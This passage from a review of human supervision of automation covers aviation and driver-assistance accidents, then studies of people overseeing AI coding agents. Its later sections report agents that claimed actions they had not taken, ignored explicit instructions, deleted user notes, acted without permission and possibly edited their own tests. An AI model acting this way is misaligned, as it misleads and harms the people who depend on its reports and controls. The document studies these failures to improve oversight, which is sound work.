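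If Bramble is right, the pilots' belief that the autothrottle was controlling airspeed caused the lapse by reducing their attention to it. They knew airspeed mattered but left it to the autothrottle, and for 17 seconds neither of them knew it was low. They resemble the operator who stopped looking at the tank's valve months ago, except that everything happened within about a minute. They would probably have acted if they had heard "the autothrottle isn't controlling speed", which suggests that they wrongly predicted what the machine would do. There is little sign that they thought airspeed was not their responsibility.

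The last few seconds come closer to the failure defined at the start. At about 200 feet the crew knew that the aircraft was low and slow, but they didn't try to abandon the landing until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. According to Bramble, each pilot believed that the other was responsible for starting the climb, possibly because the company's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. Each left the remedy to someone else, though to a person rather than to the automation. Surprise could also explain much of the delay, because an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute, the rate recorded earlier in the approach, loses 100 feet in five seconds.

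Opacity contributed to this accident too, because although the display showed HOLD, a pilot could hardly have worked out from that word how to return the autothrottle to controlling speed. The crew loosely followed a company habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching one back on, but they never had both off at once. NTSB investigators found that if they had, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and kept the aircraft at 137 knots.

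Boeing's representatives told the NTSB that pilots must actively monitor speed and glide path on final approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain it, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle problem, the broadcaster KQED reports. The NTSB concluded that the crew's errors were the probable cause and that the automation's complexity and inadequate documentation contributed.

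Asiana also wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible. Cox contrasts this with a 2013 recommendation from a working group on flight-deck automation that airline policies stress the pilots' responsibility for the flight path "at all times". The advice is sensible, but the Asiana pilots would probably have agreed with it before takeoff, and a pilot who agrees with it can still go 17 seconds without looking at the airspeed.

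### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed shortly before landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle used that reading and reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

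Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that the autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled. An aircraft with too little thrust can stay on the path for a while if its nose keeps rising, but it loses speed. A pilot who judged the approach by the flight path alone would have seen little wrong. The leaking tank similarly held its level while the valve ran out of travel.

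According to the summary of Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), the crew did not notice that the thrust was too low. The investigation concluded that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because it was already unstable. If so, they had a reason to abandon it that didn't depend on understanding the autothrottle.

This crew, like Asiana's, may well have believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, but nobody could ask them. Their inaction would look the same if they had been busy with something else, or if each had thought another pilot was watching the speed. They don't seem to have understood their situation until very late, so the accident is evidence about monitoring and about automation that hides a developing problem. It is much weaker evidence about what people do once they have seen the problem.

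### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents are a useful contrast with the autothrottle cases because pilots who have never heard of a function cannot leave it unsupervised in the belief that the machine is responsible for it.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them further forward and higher on the wing. This made pilots more likely to point the nose too steeply upwards and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like the older models, partly because training pilots on a new type is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

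In its original form, MCAS acted when three conditions held:

- a sensor measured too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air
- the autopilot was off
- the flaps were fully retracted

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the tail to push the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions that triggered it lasted. False sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The first accident killed 189 people and the second killed 157, for a total of 346. Skraaning and colleagues give the total as 364, apparently transposing two digits.

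Documents from hearings in the US Congress show how Boeing came to hide MCAS from pilots. Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later came to consider MCAS part of another system and combined the light with that system's failure light. Emails include calls to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. Meeting minutes record a warning that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Cost and certification adequately explain the decision. Designers may also have worried about showing pilots too many indications, but there is little evidence for that.

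Accounts differ on what Boeing expected of the pilots. Skraaning and colleagues say Boeing presumed MCAS would be fail-safe and never need human intervention. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure with the existing checklist for a tail surface that moves when it shouldn't. If the second account is right, Boeing left pilots responsible for correcting a function without telling them it existed.

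The checklist plan also depended on crews recognising the problem. But the same false sensor reading lowered the altitude on the captain's display by over 200 feet and the speed by 13 knots, set off a low-speed warning and made the captain's control column shake. When MCAS started pushing the nose down, the pilots were already trying to diagnose several other problems.

Van Paassen and colleagues suggest that a person watching the sensor's signal would have realized the sensor was faulty, because the signal indicated a stall from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. The pilots' instruments didn't show this signal. Even if they had, the pilots might not have made the deduction while the column was shaking.

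The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews tried to counteract the automation and failed; they did not neglect a subtask. Their accidents are strong evidence that opacity can be deadly without any false belief about responsibility, but they don't show that opacity makes people stop checking. Lion Air is the clearer example of opacity, because by some accounts Boeing told pilots about MCAS between the two accidents.

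### Two crashes on Autopilot

Drivers of partially automated cars are told to supervise, which makes their crashes more like the autothrottle cases. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The NTSB found that he had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He had at least ten seconds to see the lorry, far longer than the Volvo drivers had. The board blamed the lorry driver for not giving way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

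In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver. He had a game running on his phone. The National Transportation Safety Board cited his overreliance on Autopilot, his distraction, and the system's limits.

But this driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. He knew what the automation might do wrong and almost exactly where. It seems more likely that he wasn't looking, or had forgotten where he was, than that he misunderstood Autopilot. "Overreliance" may be correct in both cases, but the board inferred it largely from what the drivers failed to do, and people also look at their phones in cars with no automation.

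### What counts as an automation failure

Apart from one or two faulty sensors, the equipment in the aviation accidents worked as designed, so an engineer could say that the automation never failed. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what theories of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definitions.

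Critics of the Halden valve experiment said that the crews had never faced an automation failure because only the valve had broken. By that standard, the 737 MAX accidents would not count as automation failures either. Skraaning describes MCAS as working flawlessly and as designed, yet becoming uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy has four groups. The examples in the table apply it to the tank and to the accidents above.

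| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failures | The automation's own hardware, programming, logic or power supply fails | The tank's controller loses power |
| Systemic failures | The automation receives bad input, works outside its design limits, hides a fault or conflicts with another automatic system | The false altimeter reading at Amsterdam |
| Interaction breakdowns | The design hides modes, goals or responsibilities, misleads people or divides the work badly | The change to HOLD on Asiana 214 |
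| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People misunderstand or wrongly set up the automation, or training, policy or crew coordination is poor | Each Asiana pilot leaving the climb to the other |

Asiana 214 appears twice in the taxonomy and could have appeared more often. This overlap is fine for finding realistic faults to use in experiments, but it makes the groups awkward for counting accidents. The taxonomy also has no entry for an operator who fully understands the automation but believes that monitoring its subtask is not their job. The entries for hidden responsibilities and poor task allocation come close, but they describe conditions that might produce this belief rather than the belief itself.

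Van Paassen and colleagues offer a complementary classification, based on the mechanisms by which people and automation interact. They write that Skraaning and Jamieson's groups are based instead on the visible symptoms of design problems. They borrow Rasmussen's distinction between human behaviour based on practised skills, on rules triggered by familiar signs, and on reasoning from knowledge. In their view, present automation has counterparts only to the first two. MCAS followed a rule and could not reason about whether an aircraft that was climbing normally was really about to stall. Designers have to supply that reasoning beforehand, or operators have to supply it at the time.

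Van Paassen and colleagues sort failures into four classes. In a basic failure, a component such as a sensor, motor or power supply stops working. In a design-induced failure, the equipment works as built, but in circumstances its designers didn't foresee. For example, a 737 MAX cockpit door opened automatically when the cabin lost pressure, as intended, and blocked a lavatory door. Coordination failures happen when people can't observe or follow what the automation is doing, as with complicated mode changes. Systemic failures come from several functions interacting. Van Paassen and colleagues put Turkish Airlines 1951 in this class and find systemic effects in both MCAS accidents.

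Their most useful idea about who should be checking is a test of when a task can safely be left to a machine. Either little must be at stake, as with an airliner's entertainment system, or the machine must be very reliable and work in surroundings that designers can define and measure. They think automatic engine controllers pass, because direct manual control by pilots wouldn't make flying any safer. Operators who believe the automation handles such a task are right, as with the fail-safe valve. An autothrottle that can stop controlling speed on an approach doesn't pass the test.

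Other replies question whether "automation failure" is the right thing to define. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether it has failed or is working as designed. This fits Asiana 214 well, because the crew needed to know that nothing was holding their speed, whether or not an engineer would call that a failure. But better interfaces alone would not have helped a driver who was looking at his phone.

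Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure changes as the boundaries of the system widen. If the system includes the airline's training department and the regulator, almost any accident involving automation can count as an automation failure, and the term no longer distinguishes one kind of accident from another. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* nevertheless recommends widening the boundaries further, to systems of many people and machines.

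None of these classifications comes with evidence that supervisors respond differently to different kinds of failure. The Halden researchers have begun to look for such evidence. In 2024, Skraaning described experiments in a small reactor simulator in which operators, tested one at a time, face systemic failures. In his example, automatic systems hide faults in the process and work against each other. If operators catch a dead controller but miss a working one that hides a leak, that result would justify distinguishing between the two kinds of failure.

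### Approaches that ended safely

A common complaint about experiments is that a student who misses a warning light on a simulated panel loses nothing, but this does not apply to accidents. The Asiana pilots were professionals with every reason to watch their speed, and nobody had told them to trust the autothrottle for the sake of a study.

Hindsight affects almost everything else. Cox writes that 28 seconds would seem ample time to act, and it does seem ample to anyone who knows that the plane hit the sea wall, but the pilots didn't know those 28 seconds had started. An investigator who works backwards from the crash also knows which things on the flight deck mattered, so it can seem strange that three people were attending to others.

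Survivors' explanations, like those given in simulator debriefings, can be self-serving. But other 777 pilots, who had no crash to explain, had the same gap in their knowledge, so the misunderstanding was probably real. Nobody can confirm how much it contributed compared with fatigue, a late checklist and a trainee's fear of failing.

Judging how much the belief contributes to accidents would require knowing about flights without accidents. The instructor who warned his students had met the same exception on several approaches and had evidently landed safely. As with the simulator crews, the belief explains little if most pilots who hold it notice the falling speed in time. Airlines already record data from ordinary flights. Researchers could use those records to count how often speed has dropped below its target in HOLD and measure how long pilots took to respond, then ask the same pilots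 what they thought the autothrottle would do.

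## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Companies that make AI agents already have a record of how people supervise them, including when nothing goes wrong, because every approval, rejection and interruption passes through their software. To get a comparable record, airlines would have to search their flight data for the approaches that ended safely. Researchers have also planted defects in agents' work to see who finds them.

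An AI agent is a program in which a language model can use tools as well as write text. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add refunds to a billing program. The agent reads the relevant files, drafts a plan, edits the code, runs it, and uses any error messages in its next attempt. When no errors remain, it writes a summary of its changes. During this work, the developer sees messages and commands scrolling past, perhaps a plan to approve, and requests for permission to run particular commands. At the end, she sees the changed lines and the summary. She remains responsible for the result, so writing the code is an automated subtask of her job. If the agent also runs the tests, part of the checking is automated too.

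*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 percent of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

### A hidden defect and a passing check

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so on purpose because little was at stake or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

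The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden defect that broke a written requirement but passed the check. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

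Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28 percent) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. They readily dealt with visible failures, but they could hardly have ignored them because they needed a passing check to move on.

One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would give a balance of $40 instead of $0. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the mistake, a participant had to test a refund or spot the error in the code.

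Across all the tasks, participants left 43 hidden defects in place. The table shows how far their checking got.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
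| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the study required. But most of these checks would have given the same results if the code had been correct, so they couldn't reveal the defect. For the same reason, an operator can't learn much about a controller from a tank level of 50 percent. Asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk had the same weakness, and it also let the agent that had made the mistake choose what to check.

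Participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. On average, they were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. They were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking about 0.9 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they fixed the defect.

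How much participants typed was a poor guide to whether they were checking. They typed nothing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it, and may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

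Before the second round, the researchers showed participants how well their earlier solutions had done. About nine in ten did extra checks in both rounds, but in the second they more often produced the evidence that mattered and recognised what it meant. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

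A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the theory that people check to reduce uncertainty and stop when things go well again, but the second figure comes from only six people.

The study had no group that wrote the code by hand, so it can't separate the effect of supervising an agent from the ordinary difficulty of finding bugs. That difficulty evidently mattered, since success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, and from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

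### What users approve and when they interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. The high approval rate can be consistent with careful supervision, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 percent of them. Reviewing a plan is also a better use of effort than reviewing a routine command, since a mistake in the plan affects everything that follows.

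An experiment in the same report is stronger evidence of poor checking. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so careful reading may not have seemed worth the trouble. That could explain the low rate overall, but it explains the decline less well, because the stakes were equally low throughout a session. Testers may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless requests after a long run of them. The decline may also partly reflect which testers got through 50 requests, since they may have been quicker to click from the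 beginning.

Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for many users. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Approving actions has become an automated subtask, and a user who stops reading each command is doing what the design intends. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure, so the user has to recognise when her work involves such changes.

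Other data suggest that experienced users delegate more but still supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The railway signallers behaved similarly, leaving the machine to work when they had reason to trust it and intervening when they didn't.

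Part of the rise in interruptions may come from users no longer approving each step. Someone who approves every step can object when the request appears, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she stops approving steps, interrupting is her main way to object, even if she watches no more closely than before. People also interrupt for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), but 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

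Supervisors can also check one part of an agent's work and neglect another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Commands can delete data and file reads can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review won't catch the damage.

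"At least one type" is a low threshold, and approving a routine type of action without close review may be sensible. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to explain the behavior. Perhaps the difference arises because heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more requests to get through.

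Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They cite evidence that supervisors tire of approving requests, that agents produce more output than anyone can follow, and that people lose skills they no longer practise. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries over ones that invite scrutiny.

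The position paper includes no experiment, and its evidence of lasting decline comes largely from other uses of AI and from users' accounts. There is now better evidence, from Anthropic's testers, of approval fatigue within a session. It is not yet known whether months of supervising agents erode a developer's ability to find defects. This matters because programming skill was what helped people find hidden defects in the Python tasks.

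Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. Their proposed remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Planted errors would measure supervisors' checking directly, but supervisors who know about them may start looking for them, much as crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

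### Controls whose limits nobody could see

Many users rely on settings and written rules, rather than on watching the agent, to stop it from doing harm. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had reported publicly on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults.

In 17 of the incidents, a control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One user's safety rules applied to only some of the agent's edits, and nothing on the screen showed which. A corrupted file reached the backups days before the user noticed. A control that the person had understood correctly failed in only three incidents.

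Five more users treated a written request as if the software enforced it. One told the agent, in effect, to leave recent notes alone and to show a list before deleting anything, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request was easy to misread. In the remaining five incidents, the person didn't know the agent or tool could do what it did.

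Opacity also caused problems when the system was more restrictive than users expected. Some Codex users had explicitly authorised certain deletions and given the agent full access in its settings, but a hidden setting still blocked the deletions. The only explanation on the screen was "blocked by policy".

In 16 incidents the person noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and in no incident did anyone notice it before the action began. These figures don't show how often such failures happen, because Yan chose incidents for the detail in the reports. The selection also makes early detection look rarer than it is, because an incident qualified only if the agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences, and a user who stops the agent in time has little to report. Yan also categorized the incidents alone, and no second person checked the categories.

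Still, the incidents illustrate how opacity can sustain a false belief, since nothing on the screen gave these users a reason to doubt their rules. Some later switched to safeguards they could inspect themselves.

Stopping the agent didn't always end the problem either. When one user typed "STOP", the agent stopped editing, then undid its changes without checking for unsaved work. Another user restarted a program and found a Continue button on a screen showing an earlier stage than the work had reached. The user didn't press it because that might have repeated steps that had already taken effect.

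In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find descriptions of agents not behaving as their users expected. The model found 6,623, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. In the largest category, with 15 percent of the descriptions, the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13 percent it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 10 percent it reported actions it hadn't taken. In one post, an agent reported changing 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them was unchanged.

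Posts on Reddit don't give rates either, so the researchers also showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of the failures. Each person rated five categories. People expected the types of failure that seemed more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included actions taken without permission and false reports of completed work. But these ratings are expectations, and people may have rated some failures as serious because they would be hard to notice.

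### How far an agent resembles a tank's controller

An operator can compare the tank's level with the setpoint because both are numbers, but the instruction "Add refunds" leaves open what should happen when a customer returns half an order or cancels before paying. The agent has to fill such gaps, so its goal is an interpretation of the developer's words. The developer may not discover that interpretation until she finds a case she would have handled differently. Showing her the instruction she typed doesn't help, because it omits the details the agent had to supply.

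AI agents also differ from conventional controllers in how they report their work. The tank's level reading comes from a sensor that works the same whether the controller does its job well or badly. An agent's summary comes from the program that did the work, so a supervisor can read it carefully and still hold a false belief about the work. A conventional controller can also act on false information, as the autothrottle did at Amsterdam, but it doesn't write a confident summary for the operator. Tests are more like an independent sensor, provided the agent doesn't control them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents infer what an unclear request means and may modify their own tests.

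The hidden defects passed their checks just as the leaking tank held its level, so the reading people usually look at was normal in both cases. But the two cases need different remedies. The tank's operator needed a reading that her screen left out, while the developers in the Python tasks had the requirements and the complete code in front of them. They needed to know which requirement to test, and showing them more might only have given them more to skim.

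An agent can also stop and ask for clarification, which an ordinary controller can't. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Asking is close to the colleague-like behaviour that Norman wanted from autopilots, but it could backfire if users come to assume that an agent needs no clarification whenever it doesn't ask.

Designers have started to build interfaces to address these problems. A coding agent may produce a long plan for approval without marking which parts need the developer's attention. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a system for reviewing and revising such plans before coding begins. The system's design draws on interviews with ten practitioners.

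TaskVM, the interface presented in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to giving an agent a setpoint. The user lists what should change and what must stay the same, and TaskVM shows both next to what the applications currently display. If someone postpones a meeting by a day, for example, the calendar entry should change but a flight booking should not. A separate program checks the result, so the agent doesn't certify its own work.

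In a study of TaskVM, an interface for supervising an AI agent, 37 people used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. The study used recordings to keep the agent's behaviour the same in both. People's trust was 5.5 on a seven-point scale with TaskVM, compared with 4.4 with the chat interface, and they felt more able to stop and correct the agent. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy on questions about the state of the task also shrank from about 26 percentage points to 13, but this is only weak evidence because there were few answers.

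Participants' interventions were no more successful with TaskVM than with the chat interface. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat interface, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with the two interfaces had been unrelated, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Chance is very unlikely to explain why nobody did, so something about the tasks or the scoring probably determined who succeeded, and the result provides little evidence about whether the display helps people intervene. The study therefore found a rise in trust but no evidence of better supervision.

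### Who did they think had checked?

The best evidence about what developers believe comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers supervised their agents a good deal. They set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they found unfamiliar code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom took part in the interview study, add that developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That belief is sometimes false, since departures from the expected course, including from plans that users had approved, made up 12 percent of the failures in the Reddit posts.

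A developer who trusts the tests too much may still accept that finding defects is her job. If so, telling her that the tests don't cover refunds should be enough to make her check that code. One participant in the Python study seems to have reasoned this way, saying of the two kinds of test, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another, who said "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", came closer to giving the AI responsibility for checking, but may still have expected to be accountable for the result.

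One experienced user in Mittal and colleagues' survey had made a habit of reviewing the changed lines before saving them, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This suggests that the user had thought the summary was good enough until a bad experience.

Yan's incidents include clearer cases of people leaving a subtask to software. Users let the agent proceed because they thought a rule would stop anything dangerous, and several had good reason to think so. But they didn't know that the harmful action was coming, so they don't meet the condition that the supervisor understands the situation. Most of the participants who missed hidden defects don't meet it either. The four cases in which someone recognised a defect and didn't fix it seem like better examples, but Dissanayake and colleagues describe them as failed repairs, not as decisions to leave the defect to the agent.

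Weak checking accounts for much more of the evidence, including the 23 cases of general checks, the five misread results, and probably many of the testers who approved a dangerous command. Some of the rest looks like rational delegation. A participant in the Python study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he or she would check more if the stakes were high, which is how someone weighing the effort of a check should behave.

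People sometimes neglect checks without believing that this is rational or that the agent is handling the work. One of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment knew exactly which checks they were skipping, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness.
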